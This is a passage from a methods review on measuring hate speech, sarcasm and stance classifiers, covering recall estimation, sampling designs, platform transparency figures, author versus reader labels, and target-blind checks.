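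The best models tended to miss political hate, which was overrepresented among the hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores in 10 of the 12 samples. Few research datasets cover political groups, the main target of hate in the German tweets. For each language or country, Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate that datasets focus on with those in real tweets. Average precision was higher where the targets matched more closely (correlation 0.76), but it was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. This is a plausible reason to collect more varied data, but the correlation rests on 12 points. India, which has the highest average precision, also has the highest share of hateful tweets, which raises average precision by itself.

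A follow-up allows a rough check on this explanation. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day under Twitter's own policy, which did not protect political groups. In German, the share of hateful tweets fell from 1.0% to 0.25%. If missing political targets were the main problem, the scores should have improved a lot. The best model's average precision rose from 15% to 21% in Portuguese, stayed at about 10% in English and fell from 19% to 12% in German. The average over eight languages was about 15%, compared with 18% in HateDay. Because hate is rarer under the narrower definition, a nearly level score implies somewhat better ranking. But precision remained far too low for automatic removal, even when attacks on political groups did not count as hateful.

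#### How much human review it would take

A classifier that is too imprecise to remove posts can still be used to select posts for moderators to review. In HateDay, catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. For English that is 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take about 6,400 people working eight-hour shifts at 100 tweets an hour. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch 20–40% of hateful tweets in most samples.

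The 2026 study reaches a more optimistic conclusion because it measures hate by its audience. About two thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares ten minutes after posting, while 11% of them drew 80% of the early engagement. If moderators start with tweets that score high on both hatefulness and engagement, they can prevent most exposure to hate without finding most of the hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that preventing 80% of engagement with hate in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, and that reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. They assumed three reviewers per tweet; using one would cut both costs to a third. Anyone who reports recall for a moderation system should state whether it counts posts or views, because the two can differ widely.

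#### Limits

Each HateDay sample of 20,000 tweets contains only 31 to 430 hateful ones. If a classifier found 25 of 31, its recall would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 91%. With 430 hateful tweets, a recall of 80% would have an interval of about 76% to 84%. Differences in recall between the smaller samples are therefore unreliable.

The data also covers only text from one platform on one day. Twitter may have removed some tweets in the ten minutes before collection, although many explicit calls for violence remained. The team picked the openly available classifiers in August 2024, when some were already several years old. The two prompted models had only 8 billion parameters each.

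### Newer models on real posts

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 appears to be the newest model tested on a random sample of posts. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues gave it instructions but no further training, and ran it on tweets labelled under Twitter's policy. In every language, it achieved high recall only with very low precision, much like the older classifiers.

Their prompt may explain some of the false alarms. It defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, whereas the annotators' definition covered promoting violence or directly attacking a protected group. A model that followed the prompt would therefore flag tweets that the annotators had labelled neutral. It would be useful to know how much giving the model the annotators' full codebook improves precision. Nobody seems to have published the same test for GPT-5.1's successors, so the result may not hold for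 current models.

A smaller test on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, shows that accuracy can be misleading when hate is rare. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) started with the 2,000 most reposted English posts from the first four months of 2026. GPT-4o-mini flagged posts that might be hateful, and GPT-4o rechecked them. The researchers labelled by hand 33 posts that GPT-4o-mini had flagged and 100 that it had not.

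Only three of the 133 posts were hateful, so the system's 97.7% accuracy was no better than that of a program that called every post harmless. The system found one of the three, a recall of 33%, and its only false alarm was a satirical post mocking Islamophobic reasoning. Finding one more would have doubled its recall to 67%. The researchers responded by making manual inspection a permanent part of their method, which is sensible when the numbers are this small.

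### Choosing which posts to label

To measure recall, a researcher has to find hateful posts that the classifier missed. Researchers can choose the posts to label in several ways, which differ in cost and in the claims they support.

**Simple random sampling** gives every post the same chance of selection. The share of hateful posts in the sample estimates prevalence, and precision and recall can be calculated directly from the counts. However, this method requires a lot of annotation when hateful posts are rare. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a sample needs about 28,600 posts to contain 200 hateful ones, or nearly 86,000 labels with three annotators per post.

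Keyword sampling is cheaper, but it can measure recall only among posts that contain the keywords. To check whether Twitter removed blatant hate within minutes, the 2026 study searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases calling for the killing of Jews, Muslims or Black people. The search returned 90 tweets, of which 5 were hateful, while the study estimated that users had posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day in the eight languages. A longer list would find more, but a classifier trained on the same words would still score higher on that sample than on ordinary posts.

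**Sampling by classifier score** concentrates labelling on posts that are likely to be hateful. The researcher divides the posts into groups by score, samples a larger fraction of the high-scoring groups, and then weights each labelled post by the number of posts it represents. If a group has 50,000 posts and the researcher labels 500 of them, each labelled post counts as 100. With these weights, the estimates are unbiased for the whole collection, but a few posts with very large weights can dominate them.

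Suppose a classifier flags 50,000 of 1,000,000 posts. The researcher labels 500 of the flagged posts and finds 50 hateful, and labels 500 of the unflagged posts and finds 1 hateful.

| | Posts | Labelled | Hateful among labelled | Posts each label represents | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 950,000 | 500 | 1 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

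Estimated recall is 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 1,900), or 72%. But the figure of 1,900 missed posts is extrapolated from a single hateful post in the sample. If the sample had contained none, the estimate would be 100%, and if it had contained three, it would be 47%. Either result would be plausible. If the true rate among unflagged posts is 1 in 500, a sample of 500 contains no hateful posts 37% of the time.

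The 95% confidence interval for one find in 500 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so recall could be anywhere from 32% to 99%, and that treats the 5,000 as exact. As a rule of thumb, even zero finds in *n* posts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*. For 500 posts, that upper limit is 0.6%, which would mean 5,700 missed posts and a recall of 47%.

Precision is much easier to estimate than recall. If 50 of 500 flagged posts are hateful, the estimated precision is 10%, with an interval of about 8% to 13%. This is why many evaluations report precision with confidence but include little about recall.

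Narrowing the interval for recall requires labelling many more unflagged posts. If the researcher labelled 10,000 and found 20 hateful ones, the estimate would still be 72%, but the interval would shrink to about 63% to 81%. Grouping the unflagged posts by score before sampling can help if most of the missed hate lies just below the threshold. The benefit is limited because the researcher still has to search the largest group, the posts with very low scores, for a few hateful ones, and those are usually the coded or implied attacks that the classifier handles worst.

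Weighting can't compensate for posts that had no chance of selection. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues drew a random sample and a second sample in which a tweet's chance of selection was proportional to its early engagement. Two thirds of hateful tweets had no early engagement, so they could not enter the second sample. The researchers used the random sample for any claim about hateful tweets as a whole. The same problem arises when a researcher labels only posts that the classifier scores above 0.3 and then reports recall for the platform.

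Annotators' mistakes also matter more among unflagged posts. If annotators wrongly mark 0.2% of harmless posts as hateful, a sample of 500 will produce about one false find, enough to account for all 1,900 missed posts in the example. A second person should therefore check every find. Researchers should also shuffle flagged and unflagged posts together before labelling, because an annotator who knows a batch came from the unflagged pile will expect to find nothing in it.

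### What platforms disclose

Platforms can draw random samples of their own posts more easily than anyone else, but their public figures mostly describe the posts they removed. According to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta's "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The report's highlights do not include recall.

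The choice of denominator can make the same errors look large or tiny. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals was wrong, but wrong removals made up less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced. Users posted hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, so a rate just under one in 1,000 could mean more than a hundred million wrong removals.

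An average over all rules is also a poor measure of precision on hate speech. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025. Spam accounted for 10.9 million of them and hateful conduct for 923,388, or about 4%. Software made roughly half of the hateful conduct removals. If half of the hate speech removals and 7% of the others had been wrong, overall precision would still have been 91%.

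The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that the company found before anyone reported it. Readers can easily mistake this for recall. Suppose a platform has 100,000 hateful posts and removes 10,000, of which it found 9,000 before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 90% but recall is 10%, because the proactive rate leaves out the 90,000 posts that nobody removed.

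TikTok's figures have the same gap. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's software handled 93.8% of violating content in the EU without prior human review, and 97.6% of those automated decisions later proved accurate. On about 112 million removals, that leaves roughly 2.5 million automated mistakes. The usefulness of the 97.6% figure depends on how TikTok checked the decisions. Rechecking a random sample of removals would estimate precision, while counting successful appeals would overstate it, because many users never appeal. In the first half of 2026 the automated share rose to 94.1%, and TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (both figures from Drecksler, 2026).

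The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to European Commission guidance. Platforms used to publish these reports in incompatible formats. Under a new common template, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice a year, and the first reports were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026). Maynard's online dashboard combines the reports of 33 services for late 2025 and gives accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language.

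Publishing recall is an improvement, but the figure depends on how well the platform searched for missed posts. A platform that checks 500 unflagged posts per language and finds nothing can truthfully report 100%. The reports would be far more useful if they stated how many unflagged posts the platform checked, how it chose them, and the results for hate speech alone. Appeals can't replace these checks, because people choose which decisions to dispute and the cases are therefore not a random sample. This is true even of the independent body described in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which rules on disputes about both removed posts and posts left up.

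Outsiders can estimate the recall of a platform's moderation by taking a random sample of posts and checking later which are gone. In February 2023, five months after the tweets in their sample appeared, Tonneau and colleagues found that 20% of the hateful ones were gone. This overstates Twitter's own enforcement, because it includes tweets that their authors deleted. Account suspensions, which Twitter itself imposed, accounted for 8.6%. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than harmless ones, depending on the statistical controls. Yet Twitter's last transparency report before its 2022 sale had presented hate speech as one of the categories on which the company acted most.

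Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label samples of content, which is the right basis for measuring recall. But the estimates change when the labelling does. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and the company attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring and moderating systems both miss the same posts, such as those using a new code word, the posts will stay online and be left out of the measured prevalence. Having people label a random sample that neither system has filtered would reveal the problem.

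## Sarcasm and the choice between author and reader labels

Intended sarcasm is sarcasm the author meant, and perceived sarcasm is sarcasm readers see in the post. In an invented example, a minister announces a bill to deport refugees and someone replies, "Yes, Minister, throw the vermin out. My grandmother fled here in 1956 and has been infesting the church choir ever since." The author opposes the bill and is mocking people who call refugees vermin. Most readers who finish the post will see that, but someone who skims the first sentence may take it for sincere hatred. A better codebook wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the author meant.

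Linguists distinguished the two kinds of sarcasm decades ago. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) applied the distinction to dataset construction, where it matters because each common source of labels captures a different kind.

### Three sources of labels

The easiest labels to collect come from authors who mark their own sarcasm, with a hashtag such as #sarcasm on Twitter or "/s" at the end of a Reddit comment. Researchers label the marked posts sarcastic and unmarked ones sincere, then delete the marker before training. The Reddit corpus SARC contains 1.3 million comments labelled sarcastic in this way, out of 533 million. Some marked posts merely discuss sarcasm, but unmarked sarcasm is the larger problem. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, report that sarcastic comments without a "/s" make up 2% of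 the data. If that rate holds for the whole corpus, more than 10 million comments are sarcastic but unmarked, about eight times as many as are marked.

People probably add a marker such as #sarcasm when they fear that strangers will miss the joke, so datasets collected using these markers contain sarcasm that the writer thought needed one. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm has any of the usual hashtags.

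Other teams pay readers to judge each post. Readers miss sarcasm that isn't apparent from the post, and they mislabel sincere posts that sound sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy recovered 1,832 tweets from an older dataset whose builders had removed any sarcasm hashtags before showing the tweets to readers. Of these tweets, 831 had originally included such a hashtag, and readers judged 58% of the 831 not sarcastic.

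The result also depends on who the readers are. When linguists from India relabelled the same dataset, they disagreed with the American annotators more than annotators of either nationality disagreed among themselves. Even readers who share a language and agree well can differ in how much evidence they want before calling a text sarcastic. In *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers labelled 436 Yoruba texts with a kappa of 0.77, which is high for sarcasm, yet one called 46% of the texts sarcastic and another only 31%.

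Asking authors to label their own tweets captures intended sarcasm that has no marker. For iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to link to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had already posted, explain the sarcasm, and reword the sarcastic tweet to say the same thing plainly. This selects sarcasm that people remember and are happy to show a researcher. It is also slow, and almost all the contributors came from Britain or the United States. The labels still depend partly on a reader, because a linguist removed tweets whose explanations made no sense. This check and other quality rules cut the sarcastic tweets from 1,236 to 777.

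### What happened when classifiers met author labels

Oprea and Magdy had three readers label each tweet in their test set and compared the majority label with the author's label.

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author was sincere | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere, giving an F1 of 0.62 against the tweet authors' labels. The readers also disagreed with one another, with pairwise kappa below 0.4.

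The seven existing classifiers that Oprea and Magdy tested did much worse on iSarcasm than on older datasets with hashtag or reader labels. Their average score fell from about 0.75 to 0.33, and the best single score fell from 0.87 to 0.36.

Prevalence explains part of this, because several of the older datasets were half sarcastic, while only 19% of iSarcasm's test tweets were. Labeling every one of those tweets sarcastic would score 0.32, about as well as the classifiers did. But prevalence can't be the main reason, because a classifier called SIARN scored 0.74 on an older dataset that was 20% sarcastic and only 0.34 on iSarcasm.

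Oprea and Magdy probably retrained their classifiers on iSarcasm's own tweets before measuring the fall from 0.75 to 0.33. Later papers often cite that fall as what happens when a classifier trained on readers' labels is tested on authors' labels. But Oprea and Magdy give each classifier only one score on iSarcasm, including five that they had trained on two older datasets each, which suggests that they retrained all of them. If so, the low scores mean that these classifiers learned very little from author-labelled tweets, which is a worse result than failing to transfer.

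*SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a competition called iSarcasmEval, with texts in English and Arabic. In the English test, one text in seven was sarcastic, and the best of 43 teams reached an F1 of 0.61 on the sarcastic label. A fine-tuned BERT scored 0.35, and only 18 teams beat it. Choosing the sarcastic text when it was paired with its author's plain rewording was much easier, and the best team was right 87% of the time. Sarcasm apparently leaves traces in the wording, but they are hard to recognise without the plain version for comparison.

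Recruited participants wrote the competition's test texts on request because the recruitment platform restricted the collection of their own tweets. Sarcasm written this way may differ from spontaneous sarcasm. The organisers also judged that many of the Arabic texts weren't really sarcastic and hired native speakers to check them. The quality of an author's label therefore depends on the author's understanding of sarcasm.

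### Four datasets, four styles

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, ran the cross-dataset test on four sarcasm datasets:

- MUStARD has 690 scenes from television comedies such as *Friends*. Two annotators judged each scene, and for most scenes their kappa was 0.23, although they could watch the video.
- Sarcasm Corpus V2 has 9,386 posts from debate sites, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and religion. Nine readers judged each post, with 80% raw agreement on the part for which a figure exists.
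- iSarcasmEval supplied 3,801 English texts with author labels.
- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus is their own. They asked 188 people to imagine being a friend or colleague of a man called Steve, reply to him in a series of situations, and then rate the sarcasm in their own replies from 1 to 6. Other people rated the same replies, so the corpus has both kinds of label.

Jang and Frassinelli balanced each dataset to be half sarcastic, so random guessing would score about 0.50. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on each dataset. The table gives the F-scores for RoBERTa when its input was the text without the preceding conversation.

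| Trained on | Own dataset | Debate posts | Conversations (reader labels) | Television | Author-labelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate posts | 0.80 | – | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Conversations (reader labels) | 0.70 | 0.51 | – | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Conversations (author labels) | 0.66 | 0.42 | – | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Television | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
| Author-labelled texts | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

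The classifier trained on debate posts had the best score on its own data but was close to chance elsewhere. Its lowest score was 0.39, on television scenes that included the preceding dialogue. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because RoBERTa scored below chance even on its own dataset. Jang and Frassinelli trained every model for two passes through the data, which for television was about 440 scenes. BERT did better with so little data, scoring 0.63 on television and 0.59 on the author-labelled texts.

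The conversations allow the fairest comparison of label sources, since authors and readers rated the same replies. Across the three models, classifiers scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on the readers' labels and between 0.65 and 0.68 on the authors'. Authors' labels are harder to predict, but the gap of 0.03 to 0.05 is much smaller than the fall from 0.75 to 0.33. Training on the authors' labels from the conversations never gave a better score on the author-labelled texts than training on the readers' labels. Most of the difficulty with iSarcasm probably comes from the tweets it contains, and only a little from who labelled them.

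Pooling the datasets didn't solve the problem. BERT trained on all of them averaged 0.71, below the 0.77 it reached on debate posts alone and the 0.73 it reached on conversations alone. The pooled average is well above the cross-dataset scores, but the training data included examples of every style in the test, so the classifier could still fail on a fifth source.

To find the reason, Jang and Frassinelli counted the types of words in the sarcastic texts that only the classifier trained on the same dataset had caught. Those from the debate posts had many words related to anger, swearing and social issues. Those from the television scenes had more words about family and achievement, and those from the conversations had more words of agreement and exclamations such as "oh my god". After reading the data, they describe the debate posts as the most aggressive and the author-labelled texts as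 often self-deprecating.

A team studying politics might choose the debate posts because they are the closest match to its subject. But a classifier trained on them has probably learned to treat anger as a sign of sarcasm, so it would tend to flag sincere outrage about the deportation bill and miss the sarcasm when an opponent politely congratulates the minister.

### Newer models

Large language models improved scores on some kinds of sarcasm sooner than on others. In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without examples, beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa on one set of debate posts, scoring 0.79 to its 0.70, and on tweets that researchers had found through irony hashtags, scoring 0.77 to its 0.72. On iSarcasmEval, which uses author labels, the language models did worse than the fine-tuned model.

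For political sarcasm, the best evidence comes from Gole and Miranskyy, who used comments from Reddit's r/politics, half of them originally marked "/s". Llama-2-13b, fine-tuned on such comments, reached an accuracy of 0.83, the same as the average human reader. A prompted GPT-4 reached 0.70, with an F1 of 0.75. Given the even split, these scores mean that GPT-4 flagged about 90% of the sarcastic comments and half of the sincere ones. Earlier research estimates that sarcasm usually makes up 8–12% of conversation. At 10%, about one in six of GPT-4's flags would be correct.

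The table lists these results with older ones and two from television dialogue. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for television scenes. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) had models sort such scenes into seven types of sarcasm, including deadpan, polite and raging. Scores can be compared only within the same test.

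| Test | Labels from | System | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSarcasm, F1 | Authors | Best neural network, 2019 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| iSarcasmEval in English, F1 | Authors | Winning team, 2022 | 0.61 | – |
| r/politics, accuracy | "/s" | Classifier using pairs of words, 2018 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| r/politics, accuracy | "/s" | GPT-4, prompted | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| r/politics, accuracy | "/s" | Llama-2-13b, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.83 |
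| Television, macro-F1 | Readers | GPT-4o, prompted | 0.67 | – |
| Television, seven types, macro-F1 | Readers | Gemini 2.5, prompted | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Recent tests rarely use author labels. For example, *SEVADE* (2025) includes GPT-5 in its comparison, but none of its four datasets has author labels. The strongest models of late 2026 may do far better than these scores, but a researcher who wants to use one to detect intended sarcasm will have to measure how well it does.

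The prompt can also affect whether a model misses sarcasm or detects it where there is none. In *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025), 12 models that process images and text favored literal readings unless the prompt steered them away.

### How one misread post corrupts two labels

Taken literally, the post about the grandmother supports the deportation bill and dehumanises refugees, so classifiers that miss the sarcasm will wrongly label it "for" the bill and hateful.

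Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 posts about the bill, 400 for it and 600 against. Ninety of the opposing posts are mock praise, and the stance classifier labels 60 of them as support. The count becomes 460 for and 540 against. Each error moves a post from one side to the other, so the opponents' lead shrinks from 200 posts to 80. Supporters use sarcasm as well ("Sure, let's house the whole world"). If the classifier also labels 40 of their posts as opposition, the count is 420 to 580, which is closer to the true split. The errors cancel only when the classifier mislabels equal numbers on both sides.

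The hate speech classifier makes the error worse because it fails on the same posts. Suppose 40 of the 400 real supporters (10%) write something hateful about refugees. If 30 of the 60 misread opponents use hateful language to mock it, and the classifier flags all 70 posts, then about 15% of the 460 apparent supporters will seem to have written something hateful. Scoring each classifier separately wouldn't reveal this, since the distortion comes from both failing on the same people.

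Checking for sarcasm does not always prevent stance errors. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* (2026) includes a post that lavishly praised Donald Trump's business skills. The language model's reasoning included the possibilities that the praise was a sarcastic comment on his political ability and that the post's author preferred Harris. The model still labeled the post as supporting Trump, when the correct label was neutral.

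*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) measures error rates relevant to the moderation queue, using 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, under headings about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and migrants. Three native speakers labelled each entry for hate and for sarcasm, working out what a sarcastic entry meant before judging whether it was hateful. Under a heading about whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, one user answered that minibus and taxi drivers do, which is sarcastic and harmless. Another user pretended to welcome Syrians to a beach in order to sneer at them, which is sarcastic and hateful.

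The table compares GPT-4.1, prompted without examples, with BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT fine-tuned on hate speech about similar targets. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Entries flagged as hateful | BERTurk | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, not sarcastic | 79% | 99% |
| Hateful, sarcastic | 37% | 82% |
| Harmless, not sarcastic | about 15% | 26% |
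| Harmless, sarcastic | about 15% | 55% |

BERTurk and GPT-4.1 both do well on hate speech that isn't sarcastic, so the unfamiliar website can't be the cause of their trouble with sarcasm. BERTurk misses sarcastic hate speech, while GPT-4.1 finds most of it but also flags more than half of the harmless sarcasm. Many of the language models' false alarms were political comments and criticism.

Suppose that 200 sarcastic posts about refugees arrive on a platform in one day, 150 that mock hatred and 50 that express it. At these rates, GPT-4.1 would send moderators 41 hateful posts and about 83 harmless ones, so two thirds of the sarcastic posts they reviewed would be mocking hatred. If the platform removed flagged posts automatically, it would delete those harmless posts too. BERTurk would send moderators 19 hateful posts and about 22 harmless ones, and the other 31 hateful posts would stay online.

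These rates come from a small collection whose headings Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose because hostility was likely there, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. The rates will differ elsewhere, but BERTurk would still need training examples of sarcastic hate, and GPT-4.1 would still need a way to avoid labeling harmless sarcasm as hate.

### Choosing a label source

Researchers studying public opinion need to know what authors meant. The post about the grandmother counts against the bill whether or not anyone gets the joke, so the test set should have author labels. Researchers can model their survey on Oprea and Magdy's and also ask participants whether they were for or against the bill when they posted. When authors can't be reached, as is the case for most old posts, the next best choice is to use labels from readers who can see the whole thread and are allowed to answer "cannot tell".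 The researchers should then describe the result as perceived stance.

Readers' labels are the right choice for questions about effects on an audience, such as how hostile a forum feels to refugees. For that question, a joke that sounds sincere and frightens people should count as hostile. The readers should resemble the audience, because nationality alone changes what people recognise as sarcasm.

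Moderation depends on both what the author meant and whether readers can tell. Meta, for example, allows people to repeat hateful language in order to condemn it, but only if that intent is clear to a reader. Moderation labels therefore need trained readers who can see the thread. An author's own account is weak evidence once a post is in dispute, because someone who meant every word can still say it was a joke.

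Tags suit training better than testing. They supply far more examples than any survey could, and a classifier can learn from them before it is fine-tuned on a smaller set of author or reader labels. But a good score on held-out tagged posts applies only to the sarcasm that people choose to mark.

If a project can make only one extra check, it should collect both author and reader labels for the same few hundred posts, as Jang and Frassinelli did for their conversations. The share of posts on which the two labels differ measures how much the choice of label source matters for that project's material.

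## Stance and political viewpoint

A stance is a relation between a text and a target, so a text on its own has no stance to label. Someone who writes "The Greens are right to block the deportation bill" is for the Greens and against the bill, and probably also against the minister who proposed it, though the sentence doesn't mention a minister. The sentence expresses no stance on electoral reform. Rewording the target can reverse the label, because the same sentence is against "the deportation bill" and for "the campaign to stop the deportation bill".

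### Sentiment, private views and quotations

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, and it often differs from stance. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, discuss a tweet that reads "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." The tone toward Bush is positive, but a reader can infer that the tweet's author is against Donald Trump, who was in the same lineup. A negative tweet can also express support. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* cites a tweet that calls the discharge of sewage into the sea terrible, which is against "sewage discharge" but for "environmental protection".

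Mohammad and colleagues collected sentiment and stance labels for more than 4,000 tweets to see how well one predicts the other. Knowing the sentiment helped their stance classifier but was not enough. When a tweet expressed an opinion about something other than the target, the classifier did little better than always choosing the most common label. Political posts are often like this, since people attack one candidate to support another.

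A stance label records what a reader can infer from the text, which may differ from the author's private view. For example, a party's press officer may privately dislike the policy that a post defends. Sarcasm can also reverse the apparent stance. As with sarcasm, the best way to check what people meant is to ask some of them.

Quotation causes a further error, because the view in a sentence may belong to someone other than its author. *Does Welsh Media Need a Review?* (Parry-Jones, 2026) measured how the news site Nation.Cymru writes about political parties. "Plaid criticised the devastating policy" has a negative word near Plaid Cymru's name, but the criticism comes from the party. Parry-Jones first used a fine-tuned classifier to flag loaded language near a party's name, then prompted a model to decide whether the language was aimed at that party. Without the second step, the study would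 have misattributed 33.4% of the flagged mentions. Parry-Jones checked 50 of the model's decisions and agreed with 92% of them, but with so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

Some dataset creators deliberately ignore the distinction between holding a view and reporting it. Mohammad and colleagues told annotators to count a tweet that merely echoes someone else's view, for example in a quotation or a news story, as the tweeter's own stance. This rule is defensible for Twitter, where people mostly repeat what they agree with. On news articles, a classifier that had learned the rule would count a reporter as supporting a bill for quoting a minister who supports it.

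### Three datasets and what they can test

Most English-language work on stance uses one of three datasets. Mohammad and colleagues built the first for a competition, SemEval-2016 Task 6. They searched Twitter for hashtags linked to five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. They kept tweets that ended with the hashtag and deleted the hashtag itself, so that a classifier couldn't rely on tags like "#HillNo". At least eight people labelled each tweet. The dataset tests whether a classifier can detect stance toward targets in its training data.

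*P-Stance* (Li et al., 2021) is a larger set of tweets about American politicians. VAST (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) pairs comments from *New York Times* debates with thousands of topics, most of which have only a few comments. Its test set includes topics absent from the training data, so it can test whether a classifier handles unseen targets.

| Dataset | Size | Targets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
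| SemEval-2016 Task 6 | about 4,200 tweets | 5 fixed targets | for, against, neither |
| P-Stance | 21,574 tweets | Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders | for, against |
| VAST | about 18,500 comments | more than 3,300 topics | for, against, neutral |

A stance classifier could score well on SemEval-2016 or P-Stance and still be of no use for the deportation bill. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey, reports that most published work on SemEval-2016 trained a separate classifier for each target. A classifier trained this way for Hillary Clinton has not learned to distinguish between targets, and researchers would need new labelled tweets to train one for the bill.

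### The target-blind check

If stance depends on the target, a classifier that never receives the target should do badly. The target-blind check tests this in a few steps:

1. Train a classifier on each text together with its target, and score it on the test set.
2. Train the same kind of classifier on the texts alone, with the same labels, and score it on the same test set.
3. Score a program that always gives the most common label.
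4. Divide the blind classifier's gain over that program by the full classifier's gain.

In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) used BERTweet to run the first three steps on several Twitter datasets. One of them, WT–WT, contains about 51,000 tweets on whether five company mergers would go through, labelled support, refute, comment or unrelated. The table gives macro-F1, with the result of step 4 in the last column.

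| Dataset | Most common label | Text alone | Text and target | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 0.24 | 0.675 | 0.695 | 96% |
| Pairs of politicians | 0.20 | 0.654 | 0.657 | 99% |
| WT–WT, healthcare mergers | 0.15 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 100% |
| WT–WT, an entertainment merger | 0.16 | 0.347 | 0.433 | 68% |
| Rebuilt WT–WT, healthcare mergers | 0.18 | 0.264 | 0.510 | 27% |

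The WT–WT result is the most worrying because it came from a test on unseen targets. Kaushal and colleagues trained on three healthcare mergers and tested on the fourth. The classifier that never saw the merger's name came close to human experts, who scored 0.736, because certain words predict the label whichever merger the tweet is about. For example, 22% of the tweets labelled "refute" contain the word "block".

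A stance classifier can take the shortcut of ignoring the target when a dataset pairs each text with only one target. Only 2% of WT–WT's tweets have labels for more than one merger, and no SemEval-2016 tweet has labels for more than one target. Kaushal and colleagues therefore rebuilt WT–WT. They added a negated version of each merger as a new target, so that a tweet supporting the merger refutes its negation. They also paired tweets with mergers they do not discuss, labeling these pairs "unrelated". If every text appeared twice with opposite labels, a classifier that sees only the text could get at most half of them right. On the rebuilt data, such a classifier scored 0.26, barely better than the 0.23 from random guessing.

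Garg and Caragea (2024), in *Stanceformer*, repeated the check on four of the SemEval-2016 targets. Hiding the target lowered BERT's score from 0.613 to 0.601 and BERTweet's from 0.642 to 0.626. Changing the models to attend more to the words of the target raised their scores by 0.011 and 0.018, respectively.

A small drop can also occur because the text reveals the target. A tweet about unborn children is almost certainly from the abortion part of SemEval-2016, so a classifier that isn't given the target can infer it. Its answers may be right for good reasons, but the score is then no evidence that the classifier would distinguish stance towards the Greens from stance towards the bill in a sentence that mentions both.

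Commercial prompted models are hard to retrain without targets, but researchers can change the target at test time instead. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) did this with a fine-tuned classifier that labels replies to rumours as support, deny, query or comment, either blanking out the rumour or swapping it for an unrelated one. More than 69% of the predictions stayed the same in every class except support, where 40–60% did. For the deportation bill, a researcher could take 200 posts that the model labels "for" or "against", replace the target with an unrelated policy such as speed limits, and count how many labels do not change to neutral.

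### Targets that the training data does not contain

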